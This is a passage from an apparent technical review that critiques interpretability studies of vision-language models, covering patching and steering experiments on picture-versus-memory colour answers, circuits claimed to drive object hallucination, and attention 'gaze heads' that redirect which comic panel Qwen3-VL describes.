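Replacing every token's state changed many more answers, but this says little about where the model chooses between sight and memory. If H(ℓ) stands for the states of all tokens after layer ℓ, and F for everything the later layers do, then

next word = F(H(ℓ))

Replacing all of H(ℓ) with the states from the yellow banana's run gives the later layers the same input they had in that run, so the model produces the same next word as it did there. This happens at every layer, whether or not the answer is determined at that layer. Only the words after that could differ, because the model can still use information about the blue banana saved from earlier layers.

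The 60 to 84% therefore mostly measures how often the model gave the expected answer to both pictures. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues attribute the remaining cases to pictures for which the model had already answered from memory or switched to a third word, and they suggest that the switches to a third word point to redundancy across layers. But once every token had been replaced, no backup information could affect the next word. They also note that patching never changed an answer from the usual colour to the pictured one. This is expected, because both the picture and the model's memory favour yellow in the donor run.

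Replacing only some of the tokens is more informative, because the outcome was not guaranteed. In seven of the nine models, replacing the visual tokens alone had nearly the same effect as replacing all the tokens, so computation after that layer still depended on the visual tokens for the colour. In Qwen2-VL 7B, replacing the visual tokens changed 57 answers and replacing the text tokens changed none, but replacing both changed 82, so at least 25 answers changed only when both were replaced. This suggests that the text tokens already held enough information about the blue banana to preserve those answers.

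Nooralahzadeh and colleagues attribute the difference to Qwen2-VL's architecture and note that it disappears in the 72-billion-parameter version. The choice of layer could also explain it. Qwen2-VL 7B and InternVL2 8B had the latest crossovers of the patched models, so the researchers probably patched them at a greater depth, after more of the colour information had moved to the text. The larger versions had earlier crossovers. Patching all the models at several matching depths would help separate the two explanations.

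Text tokens can still contain visual information when the result for them is zero. In the object-naming task of Salazar and colleagues, Qwen3-VL-4B normally reads the answer directly from the visual tokens. When the researchers replaced the photograph with noise and inserted the text tokens' states from the original run, the model still named the object correctly in 81.9% of cases.

### Whether the model registered the colour

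The patching experiment can't show why a model calls a blue banana yellow, so the claim that the model registered the blue rests on other evidence. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues measured the distance between a model's states for the blue and yellow bananas shortly before the crossover. The average distance for pictures where the pictured colour won at the final layer was 0.81 to 1.20 times the average for pictures where the usual colour won. Simple classifiers also detected the altered colour about equally well in both groups, starting a tenth of the way through the network.

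However, the two groups may not match the models' actual answers. In InternVL2 8B, the usual colour had the higher score for 212 of 493 pictures (43%). But in a later experiment on 293 pictures from the same set, the unmodified model gave the pictured colour 83.6% of the time. The "failure" group therefore probably includes many pictures that the model described correctly. The researchers also acknowledge that classifiers trained to recognise specific colours would be a more targeted test.

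Across seven models, the gap between the two final scores predicted a model's success rate much better than the distance between its states did, with correlations of 0.847 and 0.198. But success was defined as a higher final score for the pictured colour, so a strong correlation with the size of that gap almost follows from that definition and doesn't identify what caused the wrong answer.

*Seeing or Knowing?* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence. The researchers showed three models pictures of animals with an unusual number of legs, which the models almost never counted correctly, and redrew the pictures from the final states of the models' visual tokens. They trained the drawing system only on normal photographs so that it could not learn to add the extra legs. Two people counted the legs in the redrawn pictures and found the altered number in 93.4 to 97.8% of cases.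 The information had therefore survived in the visual tokens through every layer of the language model, although it may not have been in a form the model could use to answer.

This also makes it less likely that Gemma 3 missed the sixth finger because its encoder discarded it, although Li and colleagues tested other models and a different kind of picture.

### Different donors lead to different heads

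The heads that Lietzow and colleagues found depended on what differed between the two runs. In the check that used the normally coloured picture as the donor, they selected a second set of heads and ablated those as well. The table gives the percentage of answers that changed:

| Model | Heads found by changing the question: "usually" answers | "Here" answers | Heads found by changing the picture: "usually" answers | "Here" answers |
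|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 84.9 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 40.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 68.4 | 2.4 | 0.5 | 9.0 |
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 75.0 | 7.5 | 3.8 | 32.1 |
| PaliGemma 2 3B | 95.9 | 0.8 | 35.7 | 17.4 |
| PaliGemma 2 10B | 88.7 | 1.7 | 25.7 | 1.8 |

Lietzow and colleagues emphasise that the second set never changed more than 40.6% of the "here" answers, well below the 68 to 96% in the first column. They take this as further evidence that answers from sight are more robust. But in the Qwen and LLaVA models, the second set affected answers from sight much more than answers from memory. In these models, answers from sight also depend on particular heads, which a researcher who changes only the question could miss.

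Answers from memory may also be easier to disrupt. Most recoloured pictures already led the smaller models to answer "blue" to the "usually" question. The models may have only narrowly favoured the remaining correct answers, so removing almost any useful component could have reversed them. The closest thing to a control is the set of heads that had moved answers away from the donor's. Ablating them changed 0.5 to 19.2% of "usually" answers and at most 0.9% of "here" answers. A fairer comparison would ablate random heads and use answers to the two questions with equally large logit differences.

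Backup routes could also explain some of the robustness. When Salazar and colleagues blocked the last token's attention to the visual tokens in the object-naming task, accuracy hardly changed, because the information could still arrive through the text. Lietzow and colleagues ablated heads only at the last token, which left the same route open. Their result shows that the model can answer from sight without those heads, but it may normally use some of them.

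The first set of heads is at least not specific to colour. Lietzow and colleagues repeated the search on pictures from the WHOOPS! benchmark, such as a snowplough clearing sand, and recovered 66 of the 74 heads across the five models. Ablating the newly selected heads changed 38 to 59% of the answers from memory and 4 to 14% of those from sight. Each model had only 17 to 33 usable pictures, and the difference between the two rates was not statistically significant in LLaVA-NeXT.

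Both datasets leave open whether these heads choose between sight and memory or mainly respond to whether the question says "here" or "usually". Lietzow and colleagues suggest asking both questions about both pictures. A head that resolves conflicts should have an extra effect when the question asks about memory and the picture contradicts it, beyond the separate effects of changing the question and the picture.

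### What held across sizes and families

Nooralahzadeh and colleagues report that crossovers come earlier in larger models, but this was true in only two of their three comparisons. The crossover moved from 66% to 37% of the network's depth in InternVL2 and from 71% to 57% in Qwen2-VL, but in LLaVA-v1.5 it moved later, from 42% to 52%. Crossover depth also depended on the question. For questions about size, Qwen2-VL 7B crossed over at 64% and InternVL2 8B at 55%, both earlier than for colour. But the size results are less reliable, because asking which object was smaller instead of bigger reduced agreement to about chance.

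Larger models generally followed the instructions better in both studies. InternVL2 answered with the pictured colour for 58% of pictures at 8 billion parameters and 87% at 26 billion. But with two other wordings of the question, such as "Can you tell me the color of the banana?", the larger model's rate fell to 55–57%. In the study by Lietzow and colleagues, Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy on the "usually" question rose from 17.7% at 3 billion parameters to 55.7% at 7 billion. *Bigger Is Not Better* (2026), however, reports that larger models do worse on pictures that contradict expectations, so size alone doesn't determine whether a model follows the picture or its memory.

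The important heads were mostly in the second half of the network in all five models that Lietzow and colleagues studied. Some late heads wrote the colour word directly into the last token's state, while earlier ones affected which information reached it. The families differed in how the earlier heads worked. In Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-NeXT, the selected heads gave an additional 19 to 24% of their attention to the picture when the question was about the picture. In PaliGemma 2, the heads paid about the same attention to the picture for both questions but collected different information. This may be because PaliGemma 2 lets visual tokens attend to the question, so the same banana can produce different visual states.

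The effect of individual heads also varied by model. In the smaller PaliGemma 2, ablating a single head changed 58.7% of the answers from memory. In Qwen2.5-VL 7B, ablating any single head changed at most 9.4%, but ablating 21 together changed 68.4%.

Li and colleagues found a similar pattern in six models from the Qwen2.5-VL, Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 families. They kept the image the same and told the model either to consider only the image or to ignore it. In every model, the choice between image and memory depended on a narrow band of layers, but its depth differed between architectures. The original models followed both instructions too rarely for patching, so they located the layers in versions they had fine-tuned for the task.

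### Steering towards the picture

Nooralahzadeh and colleagues also tried to make three models follow the picture more often. Their first method took the average difference between states for recoloured and normal pictures and added it to every token. The second used an SAE to raise 50 features that were more active for recoloured pictures and lower 50 that were more active for normal ones. These are the results on 293 pictures at the best layer for each model:

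| Model | Accuracy before | Average difference: gain in points | Answers improved / worsened | SAE features: gain in points | Answers improved / worsened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5 7B | 86.0% | 1.4 | 6 / 2 | 2.0 | 6 / 0 |
| InternVL2 8B | 83.6% | 3.4 | 16 / 6 | 3.8 | 14 / 3 |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 88.4% | 3.4 | 11 / 1 | 2.0 | 8 / 2 |

The largest gain, 3.8 points, came from 14 corrected answers and three new mistakes. The researchers tried five layers per model and several steering strengths but don't describe choosing the best setting on separate pictures, so the true gains may be smaller. In early tests, replacing the model's states with edited SAE reconstructions lowered accuracy by 2 to 5%. The researchers avoided that loss by keeping the original state and adding only the change produced by the edited features.

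Steering worked best well before the crossover. In InternVL2, the average difference gained 3.4 points at layer 3 but only 0.3 at layer 26. Steering the last token alone had no effect. Yet Golovanevsky and colleagues had steered only the last token, mostly in layers 16 to 21, and shifted 90 to 94% of the colour answers they tested from memory to the picture. The reverse shift worked in only 46 to 57% of cases.

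The results probably differ largely because the two teams built their steering vectors from different contrasts. Golovanevsky and colleagues subtracted states for "most" questions from states for "this" questions, using the same picture for both, so their vector could control whether the model relied on the picture or its memory. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues compared pictures of many different objects in many colours. Averaging over these would cancel out much of the information about any particular colour, and may have left little more than a signal that the colours were unusual.

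## Suppressing a hallucination circuit in five models

Steering corrected few mistakes about recoloured objects in the study by Nooralahzadeh and colleagues. *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger effect on a related mistake, in which a model's output describes an absent object as present in the picture. Weakening selected components reduced these hallucinations by 40 to 76% in five VLMs and lowered accuracy by at most two points. Liu, Zhong and colleagues conclude that all five models contain a pathway that drives hallucination. But the results would be the same if the models had simply become less likely to answer "yes".

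### Sorting the components

The questions came from the hardest part of POPE, which asks about absent objects that often appear alongside the ones in the picture, such as a fork beside a plate. Liu and colleagues found the circuits using 1,000 questions whose correct answer was always "no", so every wrong answer was a hallucination. Hallucination rates ranged from 12.6% to 15.9%.

As in the BLIP experiment, the researchers added noise to the visual tokens, here enough to reduce accuracy to chance, and restored one component at a time to its normal state. Each layer had two components, an attention sublayer and an MLP block. If D is the logit difference between the right and wrong answers, a component's effect is

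effect = D(restored) − D(noisy)

A component belonged to the "grounding pathway" if its effect was larger when the model answered correctly, and to the "hallucination pathway" if its effect was larger when the model hallucinated. The difference had to be statistically significant and exceed 0.3 standard deviations.

| Model | Components tested | Grounding | Hallucination | Total selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
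| Qwen3-VL-8B | 72 | 14 | 12 | 26 |
| LLaVA-v1.6-7B | 64 | 18 | 30 | 48 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-11B | 80 | 11 | 20 | 31 |
| InternVL3-8B | 56 | 21 | 6 | 27 |
| InternVL3-14B | 96 | 29 | 16 | 45 |

The circuits include 36 to 75% of the components tested, so they narrow the search less than readers might expect from the word "circuit". The procedure sorts components by the sign of a difference, which makes it less surprising that it found two pathways in every model. Some of the differences may be side effects of the noise.

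### Why the effects change sign

In all five models, restoring a grounding component moved the model towards the right answer on average when it had answered correctly, but away from it when it had hallucinated. Liu and colleagues infer that the grounding components carry the wrong answer during a hallucination.

The experiment's design alone could produce this result. Suppose that on a correctly answered question, D is 3 in the normal run, 0 with noise and 1 after the researchers restore a component. The effect is +1. On a hallucinated question, the normal run favours the wrong answer, so D might be −3 in the normal run, 0 with noise and −1 after they restore the same component. The effect is now −1, but in both cases the component moved the model a third of the way back to its original answer. Liu and colleagues recognise this pull towards the original answer but still conclude that visual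 evidence was not missing, which the experiment can't establish.

The sorting rule may simply have separated components that support whatever answer the model gives from components that oppose it. The logit lens results fit this reading. In Qwen3-VL, layers with grounding components raised the right answer's score by an average of 1.62 when the model answered correctly and lowered it by 0.79 when it hallucinated. Layers with hallucination components lowered that score by 0.68 when the model answered correctly and raised it by 0.46 when it hallucinated. In all five models, the supposed hallucination layers pushed towards the right answer, on average, when the model hallucinated.

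### Components that restore less together

Liu and colleagues also restored all the components of a pathway at once. If several components carry the same information, restoring them together should achieve less than the sum of their separate effects:

ratio = size of the joint effect / sum of the sizes of the single effects

Suppose five components each restore 1.0 alone but only 1.6 together. The ratio of their combined effect to the sum of their separate effects is 1.6 / 5 = 0.32, which is also the average that Liu and colleagues found across models, pathways and kinds of answer. Their ratios ranged from 0.07 to 0.69, and they interpret them as strong redundancy.

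A low ratio can have causes other than redundancy. Effects in opposite directions cancel when the researchers restore the components together, but the denominator adds their sizes. In Llama-3.2-Vision, 61% of the grounding effects on correct answers were positive. If all the effects were the same size and simply added up, the ratio would be 0.61 − 0.39 = 0.22, the value Liu and colleagues measured. The same rough calculation for Qwen3-VL gives 0.66, well above the measured 0.37, so the case for redundancy is stronger there. Even in that model, an early component's effect passes partly through later ones, and adding up the single effects counts that part more than once, which can also lower the ratio.

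Testing components one at a time gives a misleading ranking when some are redundant. The top five might all carry the same information, while a component with different information ranks sixth even though it would add more than the fifth copy. Experiments that remove components underrate each copy, because the other copies compensate for its loss.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from GPT-2. Removing the three main name-mover heads in the Mary-and-John task lowered the logit difference by only 0.28, from 2.57. Removing those heads together with eight known backups had 1.9 times the effect of the sum of their individual effects. To find backups, the researchers measured how much more each remaining head mattered after the main three were removed. This measure ranked a backup above an ordinary head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best ranking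 based on the intact model.

Rankings can also change when researchers switch from restoring components to corrupting them. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026), the two rankings were almost identical (a correlation of 0.996) when the paired prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural. With less similar prompts for the Mary-and-John task, the correlation fell to 0.15 in GPT-2 medium. The hallucination study added noise to every visual token, which is also a large change, so its ranking of components may depend heavily on the decision to restore them.

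### A shared layout without matching components

Liu and colleagues report a similar layout in all the models. Hallucination components were concentrated in early layers and at both ends of the network, and grounding components in the middle and later layers. Pairwise tests on four of the models found no significant differences, but each model had so few components that the tests could have missed large differences. In Llama-3.2-Vision, the strongest components reverse the pattern. The top three for grounding are at 3, 8 and 31% of the network's depth, and the top three for hallucination are at 18, 41 and 49%.

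The models matched even less closely in detail. Correlations between models in the strength of components at the same relative depth ranged from −0.33 to 0.24. For two of the six pairs, the data were precise enough to call the correlation negligible.

Liu and colleagues also report a mismatch within one family, with InternVL3-8B and InternVL3-14B no more alike than models from different families, but they don't give the correlation. The strongest hallucination component is the last MLP block in the smaller model but an attention sublayer 4% of the way through the larger one. The strongest grounding components are closer, at 81% and 74% of the depth. The researchers attribute the shared layout to training rather than architecture, but they compared only finished models. Tracking the components during training would test this more directly.

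### Fewer false alarms, fewer correct sightings

To test whether the hallucination components cause errors, Liu and colleagues multiplied their outputs by 0.25 in Qwen3-VL and by 0.5 in the other models. In LLaVA, weakening all 30 cost nine points of accuracy, so they weakened only the ten strongest. This time, the questions covered both absent and present objects:

| Model | "Yes" to absent objects | "Yes" to present objects | Accuracy |
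|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 8.4% → 4.0% | 84.8% → 78.4% | 88.2% → 87.2% |
| LLaVA-v1.6-7B | 5.0% → 3.0% | 82.0% → 80.0% | 88.5% → 88.5% |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-11B | 18.4% → 4.4% | 88.0% → 73.6% | 84.8% → 84.6% |
| InternVL3-8B | 15.6% → 5.6% | 92.4% → 78.4% | 88.4% → 86.4% |
| InternVL3-14B | 15.5% → 9.0% | 91.5% → 84.6% | 88.0% → 87.8% |

Liu and colleagues report the first and last columns of results. The middle one follows from them if half the questions are about present objects, as in the sets for which the paper lists exact counts:

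"yes" to present objects = 2 × accuracy − (100% − "yes" to absent objects)

For Llama-3.2-Vision after suppression, this is 2 × 84.6 − 95.6 = 73.6%. The model's wrong "yes" answers fell by 14.0 points, and its right ones fell by 14.4. In every model, right "yes" answers fell by at least as many points as wrong ones. Accuracy stayed almost the same because the gains on absent objects offset the losses on present ones, but someone using the model to find objects would notice that it missed more of them.

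A smaller problem is that the test set for Llama-3.2-Vision may include the questions used to choose the settings. Liu and colleagues say that they chose the settings on 100 questions and evaluated them on a separate 400. But no whole number of correct answers out of 400 gives the model's reported accuracy of 84.6%, while 423 out of 500 does.

### What the controls rule out

Weakening the same number of random components raised hallucination by 0.7 to 7.2 points in the three models tested. The choice of components therefore matters, but this doesn't show that the chosen ones are specific to hallucination. Weakening components that generally push the model towards "yes" would also reduce hallucination more than weakening random ones.

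The steering baselines have the same limitation. One method added a direction that classifiers had linked to hallucination, which reduced hallucination by an average of 4.1 points, compared with 7.4 for suppression. Another removed the average difference between hallucinated and correct states but did not reduce hallucination. Liu and colleagues conclude that no single direction captures the whole pathway. In InternVL3-8B, however, the classifier method did slightly better than suppression (11 points against 10). They rejected a stronger setting of that method because "yes" answers to present objects fell to 78%, which they called over-correction towards "no", although their own suppression reduced the same model's rate to 78.4%.

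They also removed the grounding components completely, and accuracy fell to chance in every model. They take this as evidence that the pathways have different functions. But removing any 11 to 29 components might disable a model, and the researchers did not test complete removal of random components. The results were less clear when they weakened the grounding components by half. In InternVL3-14B, hallucination fell from 20% to 8% and accuracy rose from 87% to 89%, although this was on only 100 questions.

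The strongest argument against a general shift towards "no" comes from AMBER, a benchmark that also covers errors about objects' attributes and the relations between objects. With the settings unchanged, relational errors fell by 36 to 47% in three models, while attribute errors fell clearly in only two, by 17 and 23%. Liu and colleagues infer that attribute errors partly involve other circuits. However, the right answer was always "no" here too, and a uniform shift changes only the answers where the model was nearly undecided. Such a shift could therefore also explain the difference if the models were more confident in their attribute errors. In Llama-3.2-Vision, attribute errors fell by more points than relational errors (9.5 against 6.5).

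A more direct control would add the same constant to the score for "no" on every question. Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, used a control of this kind on three methods that subtract the scores a model gives for a degraded input from its usual scores. On 9,000 POPE questions, the best constant raised LLaVA-v1.5's accuracy from 85.49% to 86.86%, more than any of the three methods did, even though a constant contains no information about the picture. They also checked whether each method lowered the score for "yes" more on hallucinations than on correct sightings. For the best-known method, the separation was 0.523, where 0.5 is chance. Both tests would work on the suppression experiment.

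Testing on a single benchmark can miss such a shift. *The Mirage of Performance Gains* (2025) describes a method that made a model answer "yes" more often on two sets of questions. Accuracy rose from 87.1% to 88.6% on the set where the model had answered "yes" too rarely, but fell from 80.9% to 78.0% on the set where it had answered "yes" too often.

Captioning tests measure the side effects more fully. In *Targeting the Attention Heads Behind Object Hallucination in LLaVA*, Sandhu, Senapati and Kammachi (2026) retrained 32 heads linked to hallucination and penalised object words when those heads attended little to the image. The share of captions with a hallucinated object fell from 37% to 23%, but average caption length also fell from 61 to 30 words, and the share of real objects mentioned fell from 78% to 70%. Retraining random heads from the same layers had no benefit, so the choice of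 heads mattered, but part of the improvement came from the captions being shorter.

### Redirecting attention to one comic panel

A general bias is a less plausible explanation when an intervention can push the answer towards several different targets. Gandikota and Bau (2026), in *Gaze Heads*, gave Qwen3-VL-8B strips of six comic panels and asked about each panel in turn. They scored every attention head by how much attention the last token gave to the panel in question:

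gaze score = average of A(k, k), for k from 1 to 6

A(k, k) is the attention to panel k when the question is about panel k. The 100 highest-scoring heads, about 9% of the total, are the gaze heads.

The researchers then asked the model about the main event of the whole strip, while forcing the gaze heads to direct all their image attention to one panel. A judge model matched the answer to the chosen panel in 83.1% of 3,000 cases, compared with 16.7% expected by chance. The match rate was 14.6% when they redirected 100 random heads from similar layers. It fell to 0.9% when they redirected every head, because the model no longer wrote coherent text. When the researchers switched panels every 50 tokens, the model's story changed to follow the chosen panel.

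The gaze heads also worked on photographs. When Gandikota and Bau directed them to one object, the model named it in 76.5% of cases, compared with 25.9% for random heads. Other models were less responsive, with best results of 39.0% in LLaVA-1.5-13B and 8.3% in Bunny-3B. Gandikota and Bau suggest that gaze heads may develop only when the vision encoder is trained together with the language model, but these models differ in other ways too.

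Other sets of heads can also control the description. Sets of 100 heads chosen by two existing methods redirected 69.0% and 60.2% of answers, although they shared only 43 and 26 heads with the gaze set. Random heads drawn from the half with the lowest gaze scores redirected 38.6%, so the size of the gaze set's advantage depends on which heads it is compared with.

### From control to explanation

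These results show that the gaze heads are enough to control which panel the model describes. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, call this kind of result a "control handle". Before claiming that a model normally uses the same handle, they would want evidence that it works on other kinds of input, affects only the intended concept and combines predictably with other changes. They examined 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and found that the wording of about half could imply more than the evidence supported.

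The photographs provide some evidence that the gaze heads work on other kinds of input. The suppression experiment meets the second requirement less well, because it reduced correct sightings along with hallucinations.

Gandikota and Bau also observed the gaze heads without intervening. As the model described a strip, the heads' attention moved from panel to panel in step with the description. This suggests that the model normally uses these heads, but their attention could follow the description without determining it. One could test whether the model needs them by blocking their attention to the fourth panel and asking about that panel. If the model still answered correctly, other heads could do the same job.
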